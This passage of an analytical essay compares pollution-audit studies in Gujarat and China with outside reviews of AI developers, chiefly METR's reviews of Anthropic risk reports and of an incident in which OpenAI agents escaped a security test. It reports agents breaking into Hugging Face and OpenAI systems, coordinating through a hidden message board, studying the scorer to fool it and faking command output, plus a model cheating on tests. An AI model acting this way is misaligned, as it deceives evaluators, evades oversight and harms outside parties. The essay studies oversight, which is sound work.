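The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, probably because the board rarely imposed severe penalties for smaller violations, so moderately dirty plants had little to fear from an honest auditor. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of those where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

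The average also depends heavily on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28 per cent reduction in air and water pollutants. That figure sounds more definite than the evidence allows, since the experiment found no statistically clear fall in air pollution.

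Between a quarter and a third of the plants filed no audit in a given year, although the board could close them for not filing. The new system did not clearly change that share. Duflo and colleagues found signs that some especially dirty plants filed no audit under the old system.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. For example, if auditors were paid a flat fee but plants could still choose them, a plant could look for a lenient auditor. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe the auditor it had been assigned.

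The payments for accuracy probably helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments began. Plants under the old system showed no such jump. Something else could have changed at the same time, though, and the payments cannot explain the whole improvement, because auditors in the new system had reported higher pollution than those in the old system from the first season.

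Higher pay without the other changes is unlikely to explain the result. Firms working under both systems had the extra income whichever plant they were visiting, yet they reported less pollution at the plants that had hired them. An AI developer that let someone else choose its reviewer, but gave the reviewer nothing to measure, would be adopting only one of the changes, and the experiment gives no reason to expect much from that one alone.

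Gujarat permanently adopted some of the changes in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. Accounts of India's national audit rules of 2025 differ. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that plants may hire their own auditors, and that the rules bar auditors with other financial ties to the plant but do not address the conflict of interest in being paid by it. LiveLaw's *Green Audits* describes random assignment. Both accounts could be right if random assignment applies only to audits that the authorities order, but plants could then still choose the auditors for audits they commission themselves.

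### China's official readings

In China, local officials reported the air pollution figures by which they were judged, and their promotion depended partly on meeting targets set by the central government. Between 2012 and 2014, the central government automated the monitoring network, and hourly readings went directly to Beijing and the public. The instruments that measured PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, stayed the same.

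*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 Chinese cities just before and just after each city switched to automated monitoring. Automation does not itself change the air, so a sudden jump in reported pollution would suggest that the earlier figures were too low. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average after automation. Satellite measurements of haze and readings from United States diplomatic posts in five cities showed no such jump.

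Cities could switch before their deadline, so some might have picked a season when cleaner air would hide the jump. But among the 84 cities that switched at the deadline, Greenstone and colleagues found a larger jump of 57 micrograms. For the following year, reported pollution also stayed higher than in comparable cities that had not yet switched.

Of the 74 cities with enough data to examine individually, 33 had a statistically clear jump, which suggests they had been underreporting. Underreporting was more common in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. The share of local civil servants convicted of corruption did not reliably predict it.

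Officials mostly understated PM10, which mattered to them because it determined the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time. After monitoring was automated, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and reported sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Readers of an AI safety report could start by checking the result that decides whether a model passes the developer's own threshold.

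Automation made the figures more accurate, but this comparison does not show that it made the air cleaner. The comparison can detect only sudden changes, and the government was fighting pollution in many other ways. The new figures apparently helped readers. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 per cent, although publicity about pollution may explain part of the increase.

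This reform removed local officials' control over the data instead of adding a rival account, so it was not a counter-report. The closest equivalent for AI would be a system that sent test results to a regulator as the tests ran, before the developer's staff could choose which ones to report.

### The embassy's rival readings

In 2008 the United States embassy in Beijing began publishing a counter-report on Twitter, with hourly readings of PM2.5, even finer particles. The readings were usually higher than the official figures, and people in China began to doubt their government's data. Greenstone and colleagues credit the posts with starting the change in official reporting, though they also mention the Beijing Olympics and posts by celebrities. This is the clearest case so far of a counter-report helping to make self-reports more accurate, but the account is a plausible history of one country,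 and nobody has measured how much the embassy contributed.

Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits*, asked whether readings from US embassy monitors led to cleaner air. They used satellite data to compare places with and without monitors, before and after the monitors arrived. According to Hasan and Myllyvirta, in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*, the data covered 466 cities in 136 countries, including 50 cities with monitors. Jha and La Nauze estimate that the monitors reduced PM2.5 by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre.

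Changes in American diplomats' pay support this estimate. The State Department pays diplomats extra for hardships such as bad air, and these payments fell in cities with monitors relative to comparable cities without them. The median embassy saved about $34,000 a year, more than three times the annual cost of its monitor.

However, the State Department did not place the monitors at random. If it favoured cities where people were already worried about pollution, the air there might have improved anyway. The study also measures air quality, not the accuracy of official figures.

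A field experiment in China provides firmer evidence that publicity affects conduct. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) studied appeals to regulators about firms that broke pollution standards. *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* (2025) reports that public appeals on social media reduced violations by 60 per cent and sulphur dioxide concentrations by 12 per cent. Private appeals had much less effect. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?* reports that regulators were 65 per cent more likely to investigate on site when a post had more likes and shares.

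Buntaine and colleagues think that public appeals made regulators worry more about unrest and less about economic growth. An AI developer's regulator may have different worries, or the developer may have no regulator with the power to act. Still, the result is a reason to prefer public reviews to private ones.

The embassy network was also vulnerable to funding cuts, as the treaty bodies were. The host governments had never paid for the monitors, so they could not stop the funding, but the American government could. In March 2025 the State Department stopped sharing the readings, citing a lack of funds, and six countries lost all access to air quality monitoring. Achanta and Aung (2025) report in *Air quality indicators* that a journal withdrew its acceptance of their paper because the raw data were no longer public.

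### What could a checker measure again in an AI safety report?

The Gujarat and Chinese studies could identify false figures because someone other than the reporter could measure the same quantity, and the reporter did not pay the person who checked it. Some claims in AI safety reports meet the first condition. The claims in this table are invented but typical.

| Claim | Could an outsider measure it again? | What the outsider would need |
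|---|---|---|
| The public model refuses 98% of dangerous biology requests | Yes | The requests and scoring rules |
| Without safeguards, the model scores below the danger threshold on a virology test | Yes, with the developer's help | The unprotected model and the test |
| Biological filters are running on every platform | Yes, but only at the time | Access to every platform |
| Staff finished all tests before release | No, but records could confirm it | Dated test logs |
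| The overall risk is very low | No | The full argument and its evidence |

AI test scores are in some ways easier to check than pollution readings, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and a checker can run the same test many times. But scores also depend on the instructions, the tools available to the model and how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, so two honest teams could get different scores for the same model. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges used the same standard procedures, which made a large gap between their readings hard to excuse.

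An accurate score may also be a poor measure of the danger. Waste water that uses up a river's oxygen harms the fish directly, but a virology score is only indirect evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The timing of a check matters. While Anthropic's contractor platforms were missing filters, a checker with access could have found the problem by sending a few forbidden requests. The same test would have found nothing wrong after the repair. Warning the developer can also spoil a check. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, so the colleges came unannounced.

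No instrument can check an overall verdict such as "very low" risk. A reviewer can check the measurements behind it and criticise the reasoning, as METR did with Anthropic's section on automated research, but two competent reviewers may still disagree about the verdict. The pollution studies also provide little evidence about candour, because accurately reporting a reading above the limit also means admitting the excess, so the studies can't separate candour from accuracy.

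The second condition is the reviewer's independence. Anthropic has more say over who reviews its reports than a plant had under Gujarat's new system. But it may have less opportunity to shop for a lenient reviewer, because few organisations can test the most capable models, while 42 firms audited the plants in the experiment's first year. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but say recent American experience suggests this is not enough to keep reports reliable without a regulator watching the auditors.

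## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The non-profit METR has published three external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Each time, it saw non-public material, questioned the company, and agreed that the risk was very low. But it found many weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments, and by the third review it thought the company's evidence was too weak to establish that conclusion.

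The first two reviews covered sabotage, in which a model acting on its own helps cause a later catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research results. The third covered automated research. Anthropic worries that a model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up progress in AI or weapons enough to upset the balance of power between countries.

### How METR graded the claims

METR broke each report into its main claims and judged each claim on rigour, adequacy of information and agreement. Rigour meant whether the reasoning supported the claim. Adequacy of information meant whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly and included whatever it could easily have added. Agreement meant whether METR itself believed the claim, based on the report's evidence or any other, so METR could agree with a claim it rated poorly on rigour.

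On the first two points, a "significant issue" is a flaw that casts real doubt on a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. A "critical issue" would make METR disagree with that conclusion, and METR has not yet found one. The October review called the middle grade "non-critical", with much the same meaning. The table shows the grades for the main conclusion of each report.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
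|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion under review | Catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4 is very low | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research is very low |
| Rigour | Significant issues | Significant issues | Significant issues |
| Adequacy of information | Significant issues | Sufficient | Significant issue |
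| METR's own view | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |

### October 2025: a wrong answer corrected before publication

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The company also applied its conclusion to a later version, Opus 4.1. Bowman and colleagues released the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own framework.

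For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, similar to one it had used when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.

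One of these assumptions concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning but still act on them. Someone reading the reasoning could then wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report.

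In this case, an outsider made an AI developer's self-report more accurate before the public saw it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's first answer was a lie. Its staff apparently had not looked closely enough until METR asked a good question. METR did not discover the problem itself and relied on Anthropic to investigate.

The review's wider effect is harder to judge. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one lists 9 minor and 3 significant, some of them new. Anthropic (2025) confirms that it edited the report after seeing the reviews. So the report improved by METR's standards but did not necessarily become more candid, because a developer can respond to criticism of a weak argument by deleting the argument.

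METR also tried to influence Anthropic's conduct by proposing that it avoid unnecessary training pressure on models' reasoning. Anthropic suggested it would take steps in that direction for future models, but the review could not show whether Anthropic took them.

### March 2026: good behaviour in tests

The second review covered Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

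METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises two main objections. First, a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test, and Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without studying in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognised them. Second, METR pointed to misbehaviour that made it wonder what else the tests had missed. While measuring the model's capabilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in quite the same way.

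METR also objected that Anthropic had offered very little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably detect a dangerous new ability.

Anthropic's report rested on four claims. METR agreed or mostly agreed with three and was uncertain about the other, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

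METR sent Anthropic a draft of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised risk report on 3 March. METR then wrote a second version of the review to cover the revised report, dropping two significant and six minor issues but keeping the same grades for the main conclusion. METR published both versions and recommended the first, because it assessed the report as Anthropic had originally written it. Publishing both was a clear improvement on October, since readers could now see which criticisms had led to changes.

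### May 2026: the answer that Anthropic miscounted

The survey of 16 employees came up again in the third review, which covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. By then many of the company's other tests had become too easy. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one internal test of research ability would rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule this out.

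Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the opinions of its technical staff. It asked them whether, within three months and with better supporting software, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. According to the report, none of the participants thought the model "meets the threshold as defined".

Five of the 16 had at first answered differently. According to the model's system card, three thought it likely that the model could become such a replacement, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported in the same card that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. None of this appeared in the section on automated research.

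METR had criticised a nearly identical sentence in March, as a minor issue. It wrote that the sentence somewhat overstated the result, because all five people had changed their answers only after the company contacted them. Anthropic kept the sentence in its revised report. METR's account also turned out to be wrong, because one of the five had never directly given a negative answer.

METR learned this from Anthropic while preparing its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the statement about "none of the participants" was therefore "not accurate", and raised this as a significant issue. It suggested reporting that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up.

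One answer out of sixteen makes little difference to the overall risk, but the episode shows the limits of what METR could detect. In March METR repeated Anthropic's version of events, and in May Anthropic itself supplied the fact that corrected it. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. If Anthropic had wanted to conceal the missing answer, METR would probably not have found out.

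METR again wrote two versions of its review. In the original, it assessed the report as it stood on 27 April. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the sentence, so it removed the significant issue and found nothing wrong with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. METR (2026) expected the public report to change and said it would publish a further review only if the changes materially affected its opinions.

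Whether Anthropic made the correction is unconfirmed. A copy of the report on its website, dating from before METR's review, still has the original sentence, and no corrected version appears to be public. METR has not published a further review, but this is not evidence either way, because METR would not have written one for a correction it had already taken into account. If Anthropic never changed the text, the updated review gives a better grade to a version of the report that does not exist. METR reduced the harm by telling readers to rely on the original, but it could have avoided the problem by waiting for the correction before publishing the better grade.

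### "Under 50%"

METR's objection to the survey's answer options matters more than the missing answer. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to choose the same option as one who thought it was 49 per cent.

Suppose all 16 employees had estimated a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace a junior colleague within three months. Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, but their estimates would hardly justify calling the risk "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

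The wording could also have pushed people towards reassuring answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level in Anthropic's system. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The survey also specified "modest" improvements to the supporting software, but the report left out that word. This made the result sound slightly stronger, since a model that could not replace a researcher after modest improvements might still do so after large ones.

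METR thought the follow-up conversations might have put pressure on the five employees, though it saw no sign of strong pressure. But following up with only those five could bias the result even if every conversation was neutral. Some of the eleven who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the threshold, and Anthropic apparently did not ask them.

METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because it had run randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity. The survey gives some reason for doubt too, since staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by anything from 30 to 700 per cent. Some of that range may be real, because people in different jobs use the model differently, but it is very wide for 16 people at one company.

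METR also disagreed with the argument that Anthropic built on the survey, so even a perfect survey would not have been enough. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. But progress could accelerate dramatically without full automation, for example if AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the overall direction. Anthropic also assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument for it.

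### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

If METR had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared other evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but did not persuade METR by itself.

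This was a sensible way to estimate the risk from Opus 4.6, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to release a model, because evidence from months of uneventful public use only exists after the release. METR had relied on similar evidence in March, when it wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks. Even if a company releases a model on weak evidence and turns out to be right about it, the same approach may fail with the next model.

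The lack of public reports is also weaker evidence about what happened inside Anthropic, where staff used Opus 4.6 heavily and outsiders could not watch. But thousands of outside researchers could use the same model, and some of them would probably have noticed if it could do their jobs.

Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who had no private access, reached a similar verdict soon after the model's release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, he thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards but that its process "is breaking down". METR's access was therefore not essential to the overall judgement, but it did provide details that Mowshowitz could not have known, such as the missing answer and the survey's exact wording. Such details matter because a company can dismiss a general complaint about its process more easily than a specific error it has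 confirmed.

### Anthropic's power to stop publication

METR wrote all three reviews under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic read each one before publication. In October 2025, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. For both 2026 reviews, METR disclosed that Anthropic could also veto publication because the two organisations were still piloting the process. METR wants to limit Anthropic to redactions in future.

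Anthropic did not use the veto. In March METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's, and the May review had no redactions. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a review as critical as May's. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how harsh a review it would block, and METR's staff knew about the veto while they were writing.

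Anthropic did let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way. If METR announced a review at the start and it never appeared, journalists and researchers could ask why. This gives Anthropic more reason not to veto a review, but only if METR has announced it.

METR also judged Anthropic's redactions, which readers cannot do themselves. In March it found that removing the five passages was reasonable on balance, though some information from one of them could have been published with little downside. It also corrected some of the stated reasons for the redactions. For instance, Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic's technical employees could generally read the full text too, so many people inside the company could have objected to a misleading redaction.

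In May, METR had no redactions to judge. The section on automated research relied on evidence that Anthropic had left out of the report, such as the full survey and its internal research tests, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published that evidence. A developer can therefore avoid scrutiny of its redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of a report instead of redacting it.

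### Taking the developer's word

METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith on many points, and it accepts that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. In October it tried to rely less on good faith by interviewing employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist. Anthropic asked for volunteers and also let METR contact other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

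One interview is a very small check. In Gujarat, by comparison, college staff repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings. METR could run its own tests on Anthropic's models, but it could not directly verify the company's estimates of the computing power used to develop them. METR also depends on developers for resources as well as information, and has accepted model access and tokens (the units in which developers measure usage) from companies including Anthropic.

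Some of Anthropic's answers to METR remain unpublished. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained in private, and METR dropped the issue. METR labelled this and similar cases "resolved by private correspondence", so readers know that an explanation satisfied METR but cannot judge it for themselves.

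In another case, METR made public a problem that Anthropic had told it about privately. Anthropic had tested how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious task without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught. Because the reported results probably overstated the danger, a reviewer who looked only for mistakes that made the model look safer would have missed the problem.

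METR asked its questions in private, unlike the United Nations committees, and may have received fuller answers because Anthropic could discuss matters it would not want competitors to read. The company was therefore more candid with METR than with the public, and readers have to trust METR to pass on what matters.

### Reviews that come after release

All three reviews appeared after the public had begun using the models.

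| Subject of the review | Model released | Review began | Review published | Days from release to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, sabotage | 22 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage | 5 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research | 5 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 92 |

None of the reviews could therefore affect the decision to release the model. Anthropic's account also reached the public before METR's. On 11 February, the day METR began its official review, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported the company's verdict that the risk was low but not negligible.

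These reviews were much faster than those of the treaty bodies, but AI models change faster than governments do. By May, Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's third review explicitly excluded. Some of the delay came from the exchanges that improved the reports. In the third review, METR shared its list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished texts on 27 April. A reviewer could start earlier, while the developer is still testing the model, but would then lack the evidence from public use that METR relied on twice in 2026.

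### Later reports without an external review

METR's three reviews do not cover Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company's next general risk report, in August 2026, also seems to have had no external review. Mowshowitz pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but did not, and thought it should at least do so next time.

The August report would have been a good one to review. In it, Anthropic raised its risk estimate and disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web. Outsiders could not test that model, and reviewers had no record of public use to examine.

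Two months earlier, Anthropic (2026) had proposed that governments require AI developers to engage external evaluators. Anthropic can consistently support this rule without commissioning a review of every report, because evaluators may test models without assessing the developer's written argument. It may also be more willing to accept external evaluation if its competitors have to accept it too.

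Unless the Trust requests a full external review, whether Anthropic must get one depends partly on its own judgement of whether a model can automate AI research. In February it based that judgement mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The survey was the evidence that most needed an outside check, yet it helped determine whether Anthropic had to get one.

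## Two accounts of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI had to explain an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The incident was something models had already done, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic dealt with arguments about what a company's models might do. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI alone.

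In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

### Six weeks of disclosures

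Hugging Face went public first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that its agents had obtained, and only then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, reconstructed this exchange from a later OpenAI talk.

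OpenAI (2026) admitted its role on 21 July. It explained that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but it did not state how many agents took part or mention that they had communicated. It also wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was accurate but easy to misread, because the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI did credit Hugging Face in the next sentence with having already stopped the intrusion.

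Hugging Face then published a detailed technical timeline, which Elastic dates to 27 July. In a short update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used other people's accounts on four outside services during the attack. The next day it announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, would examine the models' behaviour. According to SC Media (2026), two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that the agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and had also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure.

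OpenAI and METR both published full accounts on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and METR's was 91, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

### Where the accounts differ

| Fact | Who reported it first | How the accounts compare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | METR, 26 August: about 1,200 communicated and 700 of them attacked | OpenAI gave no number in its blog post that day |
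| Communication | OpenAI, 5 August: an improvised message board | METR agrees, and counted over 70,000 messages and files |
| Motive | OpenAI, 21 July: to get the test's solutions | Hugging Face agreed, METR disagreed, and OpenAI later gave a mixed account |
| Access to OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI, 21 July, with much more detail on 5 August | METR agrees about the days it studied, but did not study the most serious access, on 19 July |
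| Warnings that OpenAI missed | OpenAI, 26 August | METR did not examine them |
| Agents faking records of their own actions | METR, 26 August | OpenAI did not mention this in its blog post |

The reported number of agents changed the public's understanding of the incident most. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted that number with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

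The clearest disagreement is about motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the solutions, in a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could also read the agents' written reasoning. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have handed in their flags without the attack.

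The difference matters to anyone who relies on tests to judge a model's safety. Stealing answers is ordinary cheating, but agents that study the scorer are working out how to deceive their evaluators. METR also found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose records it read had faked the output of some of their commands, though only in small and obvious trials.

In July, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" pointed to a search for solutions. It came much closer to METR's account in its blog post of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI still called looking up solutions a primary driver, but added that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

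OpenAI's most candid admissions were about things neither outsider had reported. In its technical report, OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. But OpenAI did not say what instructions it had given the agents, and did not answer Forlini's question about them.

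### What METR could check

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and read, mostly with the help of AI, about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

For the first two visits, OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion and supplied about 285 records. After METR pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, some overlapping with the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test the larger set, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked in the records for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.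 Few reviewers of AI developers have measured how complete their evidence was, as METR did here. METR's check is still weaker than the repeated readings in Gujarat, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the records.

OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. It was a fair question, and the impossible tasks do seem to have contributed, but the answer also shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI.

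The agreement left out other questions METR had proposed, including whether the attack was part of a broader pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, lists further exclusions in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026). They include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and how well OpenAI investigated it. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not confirm the contents.

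METR also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. METR had to analyse most of the material with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol summarised an agent's malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. METR noticed no outright lies, but was not confident that it would have caught one.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text and limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. It admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing. That admission matters, but METR still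 showed some independence by publishing a motive for the break-in that contradicted OpenAI's first statement.

### Why OpenAI disclosed more

OpenAI's statements became fuller between 21 July and 26 August. The dates make it hard to credit METR with this, because the two final reports came out on the same day and OpenAI had revealed the message board three weeks earlier. But METR had begun work on 29 July and had given OpenAI a first private report by its second visit, on 5 August, so OpenAI heard from METR before the public did.

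OpenAI learned of the message board independently of METR. By OpenAI's own account, in the first hours of 20 July, a day before the company's first statement, its staff were shutting down the parts of its system that the agents used as a message board. They had also investigated an earlier break-in to the same system on 5 July. OpenAI called its first statement preliminary and certainly learned a lot afterwards, but ignorance cannot fully explain why the statement left out the message board and the earlier break-in.

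METR may still have affected the timing. Once OpenAI had agreed that METR would report on whether the agents had collaborated, it could expect the message board to become public. OpenAI announced the board a week later, as a company trying to get ahead of a counter-report would. But a company determined to hide the collaboration would not have agreed to let METR report on it, so OpenAI may already have decided to disclose it.

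What OpenAI said about the scorer is better evidence of METR's influence. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covered the Black Hat talk, still described agents looking for answers to their tasks. OpenAI's account did not include the agents' beliefs about the scorer until 26 August, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work informed its analysis. OpenAI could have found these beliefs in the same records without METR, but METR probably helped make this part of OpenAI's account more accurate.

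Hugging Face probably did more than METR to prompt OpenAI's original confession. It had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might well have identified it as the source of the attack. But that risk cannot explain why OpenAI later described the damage to its own systems or the warnings it had missed, since Hugging Face could see neither.

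The press was also pushing OpenAI to explain more. On 29 July, a week before the company's talk, Fortune (2026) described "significant pressure" on OpenAI from security researchers and executives. Willison calls the talk a last-minute addition to the conference. Forlini (2026) reported that a video of it quickly went viral and that many viewers found the details more unsettling than they had expected. Such publicity could lead a company to explain more, but it could also make the company regret having explained so much.

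OpenAI also faced legal pressure. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported on 4 August, the day before the talk, that 15 state attorneys general had told the company to keep everything related to the intrusion. Such an order makes a misleading statement riskier, because prosecutors may later compare it with the records. Alabama's subpoena, announced in Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), came two days before the full report. It doesn't explain why OpenAI published the report, because the company had already promised it in July.

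With so many pressures in five weeks, nobody can work out how much each contributed. It would help to compare this incident with a similar one that no outsiders investigated, but the public would be unlikely to hear much about an incident like that.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

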